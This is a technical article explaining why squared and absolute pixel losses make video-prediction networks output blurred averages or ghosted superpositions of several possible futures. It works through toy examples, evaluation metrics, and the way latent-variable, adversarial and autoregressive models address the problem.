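# Why pixel losses blur several possible futures together, and what adversarial losses change

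## Predicting the next frames when more than one future is possible

Video prediction means generating the next frames of a video from the frames before them. Researchers train networks on it because the true next frame is always available to check against, and because a robot that can predict the results of its actions can use those predictions to choose what to do. But the earlier frames often fit more than one future. Suppose a clip shows a ball balanced on the tip of a post. In the next second the ball will drop to the left or to the right, and nothing visible in the clip favours either side. A network that outputs a single video can be right at most half the time.

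Write $x$ for the past frames and $y$ for the future frames. Since $x$ does not fix $y$, what a network has to learn is a conditional distribution, $p(y \mid x)$, and a prediction is a sample from it:

$$\hat y \sim p(y \mid x).$$

*Stochastic Variational Video Prediction* (Babaeizadeh, Finn and colleagues, 2017) states the goal in this form. For the ball, $p(y \mid x)$ puts about half its weight on videos of it falling left, about half on videos of it falling right, and almost none on anything between. Such a future is multimodal, meaning that one past can lead to several distinct and fairly likely outcomes, called modes. (The word often has a different meaning, describing systems that handle both text and images.) Grain from the camera's sensor also makes the next frame uncertain, but it adds no mode because it only scatters the pixel values slightly around one outcome.

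### Hidden facts and gaps in training

The ball obeys ordinary mechanics, and a lean too small to show in the pixels determines which way it goes. Most examples in the literature are of this kind. Babaeizadeh and colleagues point out that when a robot arm pushes a toy across a table, the toy's path depends on its weight, which no frame shows. Denton and Fergus (2018), in *Stochastic Video Generation with a Learned Prior*, use a bouncing ball, whose path after the bounce is unpredictable because it depends on the ball's spin and its contact with small flaws in the floor. Srivastava, Mansimov and Salakhutdinov had already made the general point in *Unsupervised Learning of Video Representations using LSTMs* (2015) that even in a deterministic universe, the input may not contain everything the future depends on.

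*The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) formally states the opposite case. If a process is deterministic and the opening frames determine its full state, only one future video is correct. Whether a future is multimodal therefore depends on the input as well as the process, and a camera sharp enough to show the ball's lean would reduce the two modes to one. A similar case occurs in KTH, a standard set of videos of people doing things such as walking, running and boxing. Some clips begin with an empty scene, and a person may walk in at any moment. In one of these clips, the opening frames show a shadow at the left edge. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Adversarial Video Prediction*, found that every version of their model picked up this cue and predicted a person entering from the left.

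Uncertainty can also come from the network itself. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), makes the usual distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from unobserved variables, sensor noise and real randomness, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the network has not yet learned. More data can reduce only the second kind. Another million clips of balanced balls would bring a network's estimate closer to half and half, but would never show which way this ball will fall. A network trained on very few balls may not have learned how they roll, and more clips or a larger network can fix that. Either kind of uncertainty can blur the predicted frame, so it is hard to tell from the picture what caused a particular blur.

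### Models and losses

A deterministic predictor is a network $G$ that turns each past into exactly one future, the same one every time:

$$\hat y = G(x).$$

A pixel loss compares the predicted and the true frames one pixel at a time and adds up the errors. With $i$ running over all the pixels,

$$\mathcal{L}_p = \sum_i |\hat y_i - y_i|^p.$$

Setting $p=2$ gives squared error, or L2, and $p=1$ gives absolute error, or L1.

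A latent variable $z$ is an extra random input, meant to carry whatever the past does not determine. The distribution from which the model draws it at generation time is the prior, usually a standard Gaussian:

$$z \sim p(z), \qquad \hat y = G(x, z).$$

A single number would be enough for the ball, with negative values meaning it falls to the left and positive values meaning it falls to the right.

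A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns what to put into $z$ with the help of a second network, the encoder, which during training sees the true future and outputs a distribution over $z$ called the posterior, $q(z \mid x, y)$. The first network then acts as a decoder and rebuilds the future from $x$ and a draw from that posterior. Training minimises two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid x,y)}\big[\,\|y - G(x,z)\|_p^p\,\big] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x,y)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

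The first term is the reconstruction error, a pixel loss. Denton and Fergus use squared error, which follows from assuming Gaussian noise on each pixel, and Lee and colleagues use absolute error, which follows from assuming Laplacian noise. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. It keeps the posterior close to the prior. This is needed because at test time there is no true future to encode, so $z$ has to come from the prior. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

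A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs the generator $G$ with a discriminator $D$, a network that receives a video and outputs the probability that it is real. The two train against each other on one objective, written here for a discriminator that sees the past along with the future:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\log D(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(x, G(x,z))\big)\big].$$

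The part of it that depends on $G$ is the adversarial loss.

### Measures of a prediction

The oldest measure in regular use is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\hat y_i - y_i)^2},$$

where MAX is the largest value a pixel can take and $N$ is the number of pixels. It compares two frames pixel by pixel, and higher is better. PSNR is simply squared error on a logarithmic scale (halving the error adds about 3 decibels), so a network trained on L2 is training on very nearly the quantity that PSNR reports.

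The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two frames instead of single pixels. It measures how closely the windows match in average brightness and contrast, and how well the patterns inside them correlate. It runs from −1 to 1, with 1 for identical images. Lee and colleagues note that SSIM was not designed to handle shifts of position. In video, the uncertainty is usually about where things are.

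Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) comes from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It feeds both images through a network, typically one trained to classify photographs, and compares the activations they produce. At each chosen layer $l$, with height $H_l$ and width $W_l$, the method normalises the activations $f^l$ at every position, scales each channel by a weight $w_l$, and takes the squared difference:

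$$d(y, \hat y) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\| w_l \odot \big(f^l_{hw}(y) - f^l_{hw}(\hat y)\big) \big\|_2^2.$$

A lower distance is better. To test whether such distances match human vision, Zhang and colleagues showed people an image patch and two distorted copies and asked which copy was closer to the original. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time, which is the ceiling for any measure, while guessing would score 50%. Squared error matched people's choices 63.2% of the time, and SSIM 63.1%. Three ready-made classification networks, before any tuning of the weights $w_l$, scored between 67.0% and 68.9%, which closes about a third to a half of the gap between squared error and the human ceiling.

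The Fréchet video distance (FVD) compares two collections of videos instead of two frames. A network trained to recognise actions processes a set of real videos and a set of generated ones. The measure then summarises each set of activations by its mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ and computes the distance between the two summaries:

$$\text{FVD} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

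Here $r$ means real and $g$ means generated, and a lower score is better. A generated video does not have to match any particular real one. Zidan and colleagues caution that FVD, like SSIM, measures visual quality but not whether the events in a video are physically plausible.

Real-or-fake tests use human judgments instead of a formula. Lee and colleagues ran one on Amazon's crowd-work site, where each judge saw a real clip and a generated one, each showing ten frames over two and a half seconds, and had to pick out the fake. For each method, 25 people made 1,000 judgments in total, after ten practice rounds each. A method whose videos were indistinguishable from real ones would fool the judges 50% of the time.

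A data set holds only one future for each past, so any measure that compares a prediction with the true future can penalize a good prediction. If the real ball fell to the left and a model's sample shows it falling to the right, the sample scores poorly on PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, even though that outcome was also possible. For this reason, *Stochastic Latent Residual Video Prediction* (2020) calls a comparison between one predicted video and the ground truth inadequate. The common workaround is to draw many samples (Lee and colleagues draw 100) and score only the one closest to the truth. This rewards a model for producing at least one sample close to the real outcome, but the other 99 don't affect the score. Lee and colleagues therefore also report diversity, the average distance between random samples from the same past, measured on network activations.

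### From squared error to sampled futures

Squared error was the obvious first choice of training loss, but researchers soon reported problems with it. In *Video (language) modeling*, Ranzato, Szlam and colleagues (2014) found it hard to optimise, and the network they trained with it had a squared error only 20% lower than simply repeating the last frame. They wrote that this loss "responds to uncertainty with linear blurring", and that a network could reach a fairly low error just by blurring the last frame. For their main model, they borrowed a method from language modelling. They built a dictionary of 10,000 grey patches, each 8 by 8 pixels, and trained the network to classify which patch would come next, as a language model picks the next word.

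This did not give crisp video either, though for other reasons. To hide the seams between patches, Ranzato and colleagues made 64 predictions on shifted grids and averaged them. The typical pixel error was 15.1 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 24.6 decibels of PSNR. The limited dictionary alone would have left an error of 8.9. The predictions also usually froze after a couple of frames, because the method always took the most likely patch and most patches in most videos stand still.

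Srivastava and colleagues went back to squared error the following year, arguing that a dictionary ignores the fact that some patches are more alike than others. They used a recurrent network, which processes frames in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones. It took in 16 frames of real video, in patches of 32 by 32 pixels, then reproduced them and predicted the next 13. They described the results as "very blurry". At least some of the blur must have had a cause other than uncertainty about the future, because the reproduced frames were as blurry as the predicted ones, and reproducing a frame has only one right answer. The reproductions became much sharper when they doubled the network from 2,048 to 4,096 units, so limited capacity caused a good part of the blur.

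Later experiments isolated the other cause of blur, which is that more than one future is possible. Srivastava and colleagues had introduced Moving MNIST, a set of artificial videos in which handwritten digits drift and bounce off the edges of the frame by a fixed rule, and their network could predict a digit's path after a bounce. Denton and Fergus changed the rule so that a digit left the wall at a random angle and speed. Their deterministic baseline drew sharp digits up to the collision and blurred ones after it. Lack of capacity is a poor explanation, because the network and the digits were the same before and after, and the blur began when several futures became possible. Babaeizadeh and colleagues built a simpler case, in which a coloured shape starts in the centre of the frame and moves in one of eight directions. Given only the first frame, a deterministic network trained on squared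 error produced the average of the possible outcomes.

Three lines of work tried to avoid this blurring. The first added an adversarial loss, which Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015) brought to frame prediction in *Deep Multi-Scale Video Prediction Beyond Mean Square Error*. The second used autoregressive networks, which generate pixels in sequence, each conditioned on those before it. These models produced sharp frames but were very slow. Babaeizadeh and colleagues report that even a version built for speed needed more than a minute to produce one second of 64-by-64-pixel video. The third was variational. Babaeizadeh and colleagues presented their 2017 model as the first with latent variables to predict several frames of real video. Denton and Fergus followed with a prior learned from the past frames, so that its uncertainty can be high when an object bounces and low when it moves freely.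 Hu's 2022 thesis, *Neural World Models for Computer Vision*, sorts probabilistic models into these same three families. In 2018, Lee and colleagues combined the adversarial and variational approaches by training one network with both GAN and VAE objectives.

*Sequence-Adaptive Video Prediction in Continuous Streams using Diffusion Noise Optimization* (2025) describes a progression from deterministic models, which collapse to an average of possible futures, to stochastic models and then to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Zidan and colleagues give a fuller history in their 2026 survey. Early networks regressed the next frame directly and blurred it because they averaged over the possible futures. Researchers addressed this with latent variables, and then by combining latent variables with adversarial training. Models that predict video as a sequence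 of discrete tokens came next, followed by large diffusion models. Zidan and colleagues credit the early stochastic models, most of which predicted 10 to 30 small frames, with establishing that video prediction is a problem of estimating a distribution.

This account describes the ideas well, but their chronology is less tidy. Frame prediction models used an adversarial loss about two years before Babaeizadeh and colleagues added latent variables, and one of the earliest networks discussed here, the 2014 patch classifier, was already trained without squared error.

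## Why the average of the possible futures has the lowest expected pixel error

The blurring that Ranzato and colleagues saw under squared error in 2014 follows from a few lines of algebra. When several futures could follow the same past, a larger network or more data will not remove the blur.

### Squared error and the conditional mean

Fix one past $x$. The network has to output a single frame $a$ without knowing which future $y$ will occur. Write $\mu$ for the conditional mean, the average of all possible next frames given that past, each weighted by its probability:

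$$\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid x].$$

To find what the prediction $a$ costs on average, add and subtract $\mu$ inside the squared error and multiply out:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|y-a\|^2 \mid x\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\|y-\mu\|^2 \mid x\big] + \|\mu-a\|^2 + 2\,(\mu-a)^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}[y-\mu \mid x].$$

The last term is zero, because deviations from a mean average out to nothing. *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) gives this proof for vectors, so it covers a whole frame as well as a single pixel. Two terms remain:

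$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|y-a\|^2 \mid x\big] = V(x) + \|\mu(x)-a\|^2.$$

Here $V(x)$ is the sum of the variances of all the pixels. It does not depend on $a$, so no prediction can reduce it. The other term is the squared distance between the prediction and the conditional mean, which is zero only when they are the same frame. The conditional mean therefore has a lower expected error than any other frame, including every possible next frame that differs from it.

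Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, uses calculus to derive the same result for a single number. The derivative of the expected squared error with respect to the prediction $a$ is $2a - 2\,\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]$, which is zero at the mean. The second derivative is 2 everywhere, so there is no other minimum.

The lowest squared error that any predictor can reach is the average of $V(x)$ over all the pasts in the data. *Optimal Linear Interpolation under Differential Information* (2026) describes this minimum as the expected conditional variance. Training moves a network's error towards this minimum and its output towards $\mu$. For the ball balanced on a post, better training makes the output look more like a double exposure of the ball falling both ways.

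$\mu$ need not be a frame that could occur. Mathieu and colleagues point out that if a pixel has two equally likely values, the value halfway between them minimises the squared error even if the pixel almost never takes it. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) gives a similar example, in which an observer sees a number that can only be −1, 0 or 1 with Gaussian noise added. The estimate of that number that minimises the squared error can fall anywhere between −1 and 1.

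### One white pixel on a black strip

For example, a video might show a row of black pixels, with value 0, in which one white pixel, with value 1, is about to appear at place A or place B with equal probability. All the other pixels stay black, so only the pixels at A and B matter, and their two possible futures are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$.

The mean of the possible futures is $(0.5, 0.5)$, two grey pixels at half brightness. A frame like this, which shows several possible futures faintly at once, is called a superposition. Whichever future occurs, both pixels are off by 0.5, so the squared error is $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$.

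If the network draws the object at place A, its squared error is 0 half the time. The other half, it draws a white pixel where there is none and misses the real one, for an error of 2. The average is 1. An entirely black strip always misses one pixel, so its error is also 1. A picture of one of the two real futures therefore scores no better than a picture with no object in it, and an impossible picture with two faint objects has half the average error of either.

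Changing the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 changes little. The mean is $(0.6, 0.4)$ and has an expected error of 0.48, while predicting the likelier place has an expected error of 0.8. With three equally likely places, the mean contains three pixels at one third brightness, and its expected error is $2/3$. A black strip still has an expected error of 1, but predicting a single place is now worse, at $4/3$. In general, with $n$ equally likely places, the expected error is $1 - 1/n$ for the mean, 1 for the black strip and $2(1 - 1/n)$ for a single white pixel. With eight places, the number of directions in the moving-shapes test of Babaeizadeh and colleagues, these errors are 0.875, 1 and 1.75, so the mean, with its pixels at one eighth brightness, is only slightly better than the black strip.

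Fiquet and Simoncelli (2024), in *Video prediction using score-based conditional density estimation*, tested a similar case of two possible futures on real networks. In their artificial videos, two disks drift across a plain background and one passes in front of the other. The larger disk is always nearer, so when the disks are the same size, nothing indicates which will be in front. Fiquet and Simoncelli trained a network with squared error to recover the next frame from a noisy copy of it and the two previous frames. They then replaced the noisy copy with pure noise, so the network could use only the past frames. For equal disks, the output was a blurry mixture of the two possible overlaps, as the algebra predicts. When they used such outputs as past frames for further predictions, the picture decayed into an uninformative image within a few steps. The network had still learned both outcomes,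 because when they used it to remove the noise gradually over many steps, it produced sharp frames, with each disk in front about half the time.

### Why a random correct future costs twice as much

Suppose a model does exactly what a probabilistic predictor should do and draws $\hat y$ from the true distribution $p(y \mid x)$. The draw is independent of the future that really occurs. For any particular draw, the expected squared error is $V(x) + \|\mu - \hat y\|^2$, by the same split as before. But $\hat y$ has the same distribution as $y$, so its average squared distance from $\mu$ is also $V(x)$. Altogether,

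$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|y-\hat y\|^2 \mid x\big] = V(x) + V(x) = 2V(x).$$

A perfect sampler has exactly twice the expected squared error of the conditional mean. On the strip, picking a place at random has an expected squared error of 1, and the superposition has 0.5. In PSNR, the difference is $10\log_{10} 2$, or about 3 decibels. Blau and Michaeli derive this factor of two for image restoration as part of a theorem about accuracy and realism, and *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad, 2024) states that the sampler's error is precisely twice the minimum.

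*Harmonizing Maximum Likelihood with GANs for Multimodal Conditional Generation* (Lee, Ha and Kim, 2019) splits the expected squared error of a random output, even one from an imperfect sampler, into three parts: the variance of the true future, the squared distance between the average output and the average future, and the variance of the output itself. Because of the third part, any variation between samples adds to the loss. A network that receives random noise as an extra input can therefore lower its squared error by ignoring the noise and giving the same answer every time.

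Averaging several samples recovers the lost accuracy. The mean of $P$ independent draws has a variance of $V/P$, so its expected squared error is $V(1 + 1/P)$. Compared with this average, a single draw has an error larger by a factor of

$$\frac{2V}{V(1+1/P)} = \frac{2P}{P+1}.$$

Averaging two draws on the strip lowers the error from 1 to 0.75, and averaging eight gains 2.5 of the available 3 decibels in PSNR. *A Conditional Normalizing Flow for Accelerated Multi-Coil MR Imaging* (2023) uses this formula to test samplers that reconstruct medical scans from incomplete measurements. If a model draws from the right distribution, its PSNR should rise along the predicted curve as more of its samples are averaged. One of the tested models followed the curve almost perfectly. This check is useful because, in theory, a single sample from a correct model must have a higher error than the average,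 and a sampler without that higher error would have too little variety.

### Absolute error and the median

Absolute error has a different minimiser. Consider one pixel, and let $F(a)$ be the probability that its true value is at most $a$. Raising the prediction slightly moves it further from every value below it and closer to every value above it, by the same small amount in each case. The slope of the expected absolute error is therefore the probability below minus the probability above:

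$$\frac{d}{da}\,\mathbb{E}\big[|y-a| \mid x\big] = F(a) - \big(1-F(a)\big) = 2F(a) - 1.$$

The derivative of the expected absolute error is zero where $F(a) = 1/2$, at the median. Berzal derives this with subgradients, which are needed because the absolute value has a corner at zero.

On the strip, every pixel is black or white, and the median is whichever of the two is more likely. If a pixel will be white with probability $p$, predicting the brightness $a$ costs

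$$p(1-a) + (1-p)a = p + (1-2p)\,a.$$

This is a straight line in $a$. When $p$ is above one half, the line slopes down and the best prediction is full white. When $p$ is below one half, the best prediction is black. At exactly one half, the line is flat and every brightness has the same expected error. With two equally likely places, the superposition, the single white pixel and the black strip therefore all have an expected error of 1, as does any other mixture of greys at the two places. In this case, absolute error favors neither sharp frames nor blurred ones.

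Expected absolute error is lowest when each pixel takes the colour it is more likely to have. If the object appears at place A with probability 0.6 and at place B with probability 0.4, the best prediction is a sharp frame with a single white pixel at A. If three places are equally likely, each is white only a third of the time, so the best prediction is black at all three. The object vanishes from the prediction even though it appears in every possible future.

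| Prediction | Two places, 0.5 / 0.5: squared, absolute | Two places, 0.6 / 0.4: squared, absolute | Three equal places: squared, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the futures | **0.5**, 1 | **0.48**, 0.96 | **0.67**, 1.33 |
| White pixel at one place (the likelier, if there is one) | 1, 1 | 0.8, **0.8** | 1.33, 1.33 |
| Black strip | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, **1** |
| Place drawn at random from the true probabilities | 1, 1 | 0.96, 0.96 | 1.33, 1.33 |

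Bold marks the lowest error unless there is a tie. The two errors are equal for every frame with only black and white pixels, because each pixel is off by 0 or 1, and squaring changes neither.

Larger objects are more likely to remain in a prediction that minimizes absolute error, because their possible positions overlap. Suppose a white bar three pixels wide can land in three equally likely positions, each one pixel further to the right. The five pixels it might cover are white with probabilities 1/3, 2/3, 1, 2/3 and 1/3. Averaging the three outcomes produces a ramp from dark to bright and back. The majority rule produces black, white, white, white, black, which is a sharp bar in the middle position. This is one reason L1 predictions often look crisper than L2 predictions when the uncertainty is small compared with the object.

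In a photograph, a pixel may belong to a window in one future, a wheel in another and the road in a third, and the median of those values can be a colour from an unrelated part of the scene. Geng, Hamilton and Owens (2021), in *Comparing Correspondences*, tested this with a car whose horizontal position varied at random around the centre of the frame. They searched for the single image with the lowest expected error, and it was blurry under both absolute and squared error. Under absolute error, the blur was more obvious when the car's range was 30% of the image width than when it was 20%.

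Geng and colleagues then used optical flow, an estimate of how each point has moved between two images, to match up corresponding pixels before measuring the error. With this loss, the best image showed a sharp car in the middle of the range. The uncertainty about the car had not changed, so the blur had come from comparing pixels at fixed positions. On KITTI, a set of videos filmed from a moving car, the change reduced the LPIPS distance of a network trained with squared error from 0.499 to 0.403 and raised its SSIM from 0.544 to 0.563.

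These results concern the best possible prediction under each loss, and a trained network may fall well short of it. Mathieu and colleagues found that, on the moving parts of the next frame, their network trained on absolute error had a PSNR of 28.7 decibels, while the one trained on squared error had 27.6. If both had reached their optimum, the network trained on squared error should have had the lower squared error and, very likely, the higher PSNR. Its lower PSNR suggests that it was still some way from the conditional mean, so part of the blur in its frames may have come from incomplete learning.

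### The noise that each loss assumes

Choosing a loss amounts to choosing a probability distribution for the pixels. A common way to train a model is to maximise the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the real data, or equivalently to minimise its negative logarithm. Suppose the model treats each pixel as its prediction $a$ plus Gaussian noise with a fixed variance $\sigma^2$. The negative log-likelihood of the true value $y$ is then

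$$-\log p(y) = \frac{(y-a)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant},$$

so maximising the likelihood means minimising squared error. A Gaussian has a single peak, and the best place to centre it is the mean of the data, even if the data have two peaks with nothing between them. With Laplacian noise, whose density falls off as $e^{-|y-a|/b}$, the same step leads to absolute error and the median.

A network can also predict the variance of each pixel along with its value. Lee, Ha and Kim give the loss for this case. With $m$ for the predicted value and $v$ for the predicted variance, it is half of

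$$\log v + \frac{(y-m)^2}{v}.$$

The best $m$ is still the mean for any $v$. For the strip with two equally likely places, the optimum is a brightness of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25 at both. The variance correctly marks where the prediction is uncertain, but the predicted picture is the same superposition of the two futures.

The third common choice treats a pixel as a coin toss that comes up white with probability $a$. This is a Bernoulli distribution, and its negative log-likelihood is the binary cross-entropy. If the true probability of white is $p$, the expected loss and its derivative are

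$$-p\log a - (1-p)\log(1-a), \qquad -\frac{p}{a} + \frac{1-p}{1-a}.$$

The derivative is zero at $a = p$. A pixel that is either 0 or 1 has a mean of $p$, so cross-entropy has the same optimum as squared error, which on the strip is $(0.5, 0.5)$. These numbers are correct as probabilities, since each place has an even chance of turning white, and they produce ghosts only when displayed as brightness.

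| Loss | Assumed distribution of a pixel | Best prediction | Strip with three equal places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (L2) | Gaussian | Mean | Three ghosts at 1/3 |
| Absolute error (L1) | Laplace | Median | Black |
| Binary cross-entropy | Bernoulli | Mean | Three ghosts at 1/3 |

### Pixels sampled independently

A Gaussian is too simple a shape for a pixel with two likely values, but a network can use a more flexible distribution. For instance, it can output a separate probability for each of the 256 brightness levels, which allows any number of peaks. This can describe each pixel correctly on its own, but the network usually has to describe millions of pixels at once, and their values depend on one another.

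On the strip with two equal places, a network of this type gives each place a probability of one half for white. To generate a frame, it draws each pixel independently, like tossing two coins. Both pixels come out white a quarter of the time, and neither does another quarter of the time. The frame contains exactly one white pixel, as every real future does, only half the time. With three equal places, the share of valid frames falls to 4/9. For an object ten pixels in size with two possible places that don't overlap, a valid frame needs all ten pixels white in one place and all ten black in the other, which happens in only about one frame in 524,000. Nearly all the other frames show white pixels scattered over both places. Choosing the most likely value at each pixel instead of a random one doesn't help, since with three equal places it leaves the strip black.

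Expected pixel error cannot reveal this fault. On the two-place strip, independent coin tosses have an expected squared error of 1, the same as drawing a valid future. The error is a sum over pixels, so its expected value depends only on how each pixel varies by itself, which the independent model gets right.

The likelihood of the whole frame does show the difference. The independent model gives each of the two futures a probability of 1/4, for a negative log-likelihood of $2\ln 2$, or about 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A model that allows only frames with exactly one white pixel gives each future a probability of 1/2, for a loss of about 0.69 nats.

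*Video Pixel Networks* (Kalchbrenner, van den Oord and colleagues, 2016) describes the same fault with a robot arm that is about to move left or right. Two neighbouring pixels drawn independently may come from different futures, one showing the arm moving left and the other right. Over several frames these inconsistencies build up and produce blurring, among other faults.

Their solution was an autoregressive model, which relies on the chain rule of probability. The rule holds for any distribution:

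$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i} p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x).$$

On the two-place strip, the model first draws the pixel at A, which is white with probability 1/2. The probability of white at B is then 0 if A is white and 1 if A is black, so every frame now has exactly one white pixel. With three places, the model draws white at the first with probability 1/3. If the first is black, it draws white at the second with probability 1/2, and if both are black, it always draws white at the third. Each place is still white a third of the time, and every frame has exactly one white pixel.

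Kalchbrenner and colleagues compared this model with a baseline that used the same encoders for past frames but predicted the pixels of a new frame independently. On Moving MNIST, where the lowest possible loss was 86.3 nats per frame, the baseline reached 110.1 and the full model 87.6. Part of this gain arises because, when computing the likelihood, the full model is given the true values of the pixels above and to the left of the one it is predicting, which often include half a digit. But the full model's generated frames also stayed sharp, even when they departed from the true video, while the baseline's became more blurred with each step. On videos of robot arms pushing objects, the baseline's negative log-likelihood was 2.08 and the full model's was 0.64.

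Such models are slow because one second of video at 64 by 64 pixels takes roughly 100,000 sequential draws. Newer models apply the chain rule to larger units. *CanvasMAR* (2025) describes video models that draw image tokens (compact codes for parts of a frame) one at a time or in sets. Drawing a set at once is faster, but the strip's problem can return within the set if the model draws its tokens independently. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, attributes the sharper output of PixelCNN, an earlier pixel-by-pixel image model, to modeling pixels jointly.

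### Ghosting and blur

So far the mean has consisted of separate ghosts, but most poor video predictions look smeared. Averaging can produce either effect, depending on how the possible futures are spread out.

Suppose the next frame is the current picture $f$ shifted as a whole by an unknown displacement $s$, which has the probability density $q(s)$. At position $u$, the mean of the possible frames is

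$$\mu(u) = \int q(s)\, f(u-s)\, ds = (q * f)(u).$$

The mean frame is the original picture convolved with $q$, the distribution of displacements, so each point is spread out according to $q$. For example, a single white pixel on a black strip becomes a pattern whose brightness follows $q$. If $q$ has two narrow peaks, the result is two faint copies of the picture. If $q$ is one broad hump, each point becomes a smudge shaped like $q$, as in a photograph taken with a shaking camera.

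To find out which details survive, break the picture into wave patterns of different frequencies. Shifting a pattern of frequency $k$ by $s$ multiplies it by $e^{-2\pi i k s}$, which changes where its peaks fall but not its strength. Averaging over all the shifts multiplies it by

$$\phi(k) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-2\pi i k s}\big],$$

and the size of this number is never more than 1. The patterns partly cancel because their peaks fall in different places. For Gaussian displacements with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels, the remaining strength is $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2k^2}$. If $\sigma$ is one pixel, a pattern that repeats every 20 pixels keeps 95% of its contrast, one that repeats every 4 pixels keeps 29%, and one that repeats every 2 pixels keeps less than 1%. Broad shapes stay recognisable while edges soften and texture disappears.

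For two equally likely positions a distance $d$ apart, a pattern of frequency $k$ keeps a fraction $|\cos(\pi k d)|$ of its strength. This fraction rises and falls with frequency instead of shrinking steadily, so many fine patterns keep their full contrast and each ghost keeps its sharp edges. Real scenes often have both kinds of uncertainty. A car at a junction may turn left or right, which gives two ghosts, and its exact speed is unknown either way, which blurs each ghost.

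*Walrus* (2025), a paper on a model that predicts the motion of fluids and other continuous materials, deliberately uses the cancellation. Changing an image's resolution can introduce aliasing, or patterns that were not in the original. The method shifts the input by a random amount and undoes the shift in the output. This realigns the true pattern each time but leaves the false ones with a random phase, so they cancel to zero when averaged over all shifts. In frame prediction, the shift can't be undone because it isn't known in advance, so the cancellation removes real detail.

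Some video networks carry out this convolution explicitly. Finn, Goodfellow and Levine (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning for Physical Interaction through Video Prediction*, built a model that predicts where pixels move instead of drawing the next frame from scratch. In one version, the network outputs, for each pixel of the new frame, a set of probabilities $\hat m$ over the nearby positions it may have come from. The new pixel is then the weighted average of the old ones:

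$$\hat I_t(u,v) = \sum_{k,l} \hat m_{uv}(k,l)\, \hat I_{t-1}(u-k,\, v-l).$$

When the network is sure of the motion, one probability is close to 1 and the pixel moves without losing sharpness. When it is unsure, the formula averages over the possible motions, so even perfectly accurate probabilities give a blurred frame. Finn and colleagues trained the model with squared error, which they note is minimized in expectation by predicting the mean pixel values. They found that predictions got worse further into the future, as uncertainty increased.

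Averaging the possible images causes blur even when they differ very little. *Posterior Sampling for Image Restoration using Explicit Patch Priors* (2021) describes a method that restores a blurred photograph by sampling sharp images consistent with it. Two samples were almost impossible to tell apart by eye, but they differed in the finest details, so the average of 20 samples was visibly blurrier than any single one. The average also had a higher PSNR.

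The extreme case is a zebra pattern of black and white stripes, an example Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) use in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*. Shifting the pattern by the width of one stripe swaps black and white everywhere. The shifted pattern looks the same to a person, but every pixel is wrong by the full range from black to white. A flat grey image is wrong by only half that range at each pixel, so its Euclidean distance from the original (the square root of the summed squared error) is half that of the shifted stripes, and its squared error is a quarter as large.

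If a network doesn't know which of the two alignments will occur and commits to one set of stripes, it is exactly right half the time and completely wrong the other half, so its expected squared error is 0.5 per pixel. Grey has an error of 0.25 whichever alignment occurs, which is again half the expected error of committing. The convolution also gives exactly grey, because shifting one copy by half a repeat puts its peaks on the other's troughs. In grass, hair or woven cloth, where the pattern may repeat every few pixels, being uncertain about the motion by a pixel or two can wipe out the texture while hardly changing the object's outline.

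## How a variational autoencoder still superimposes futures

A latent variable should, in principle, remove the blur. On the strip with two equally likely places, a decoder could draw the white pixel at A whenever $z$ is positive and at B whenever $z$ is negative. Every sample would then be sharp, and both futures would appear equally often because the standard Gaussian prior makes each sign equally likely. Squared error would not blur the frames, because the encoder receives the true future during training and can encode it in the sign of $z$, so the decoder would have only one possible frame to predict for each sign.

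VAEs have a reputation for blurry output. The decoder still averages the futures that share a value of $z$, though it no longer averages all the futures that can follow one past.

### The best decoder for a given encoder

Hold the encoder fixed, and suppose that the past $x$ has $n$ equally likely futures $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The encoder gives each future its own posterior, $q(z \mid x, y_i)$. When the decoder receives a particular $z$, it cannot see which future produced it. If it outputs the frame $a$, the expected squared error at that $z$ is proportional to

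$$\sum_i q(z \mid x, y_i)\, \|y_i - a\|^2.$$

This is the earlier problem of predicting one frame for several futures, with the encoder's densities in place of the probabilities. The solution is again a mean:

$$G^*(x,z) = \sum_i w_i(z)\, y_i, \qquad w_i(z) = \frac{q(z \mid x, y_i)}{\sum_j q(z \mid x, y_j)}.$$

By Bayes' rule, $w_i(z)$ is the probability that future $i$ produced this $z$. If some futures are more likely than others, each density is also multiplied by the probability of its future. *Taming VAEs* (Rezende and Viola, 2018) and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) derive this formula for single images. The weights are all 0 or 1 only if the encoder maps each future to its own region. Wherever two posteriors overlap, the best decoder outputs a superposition.

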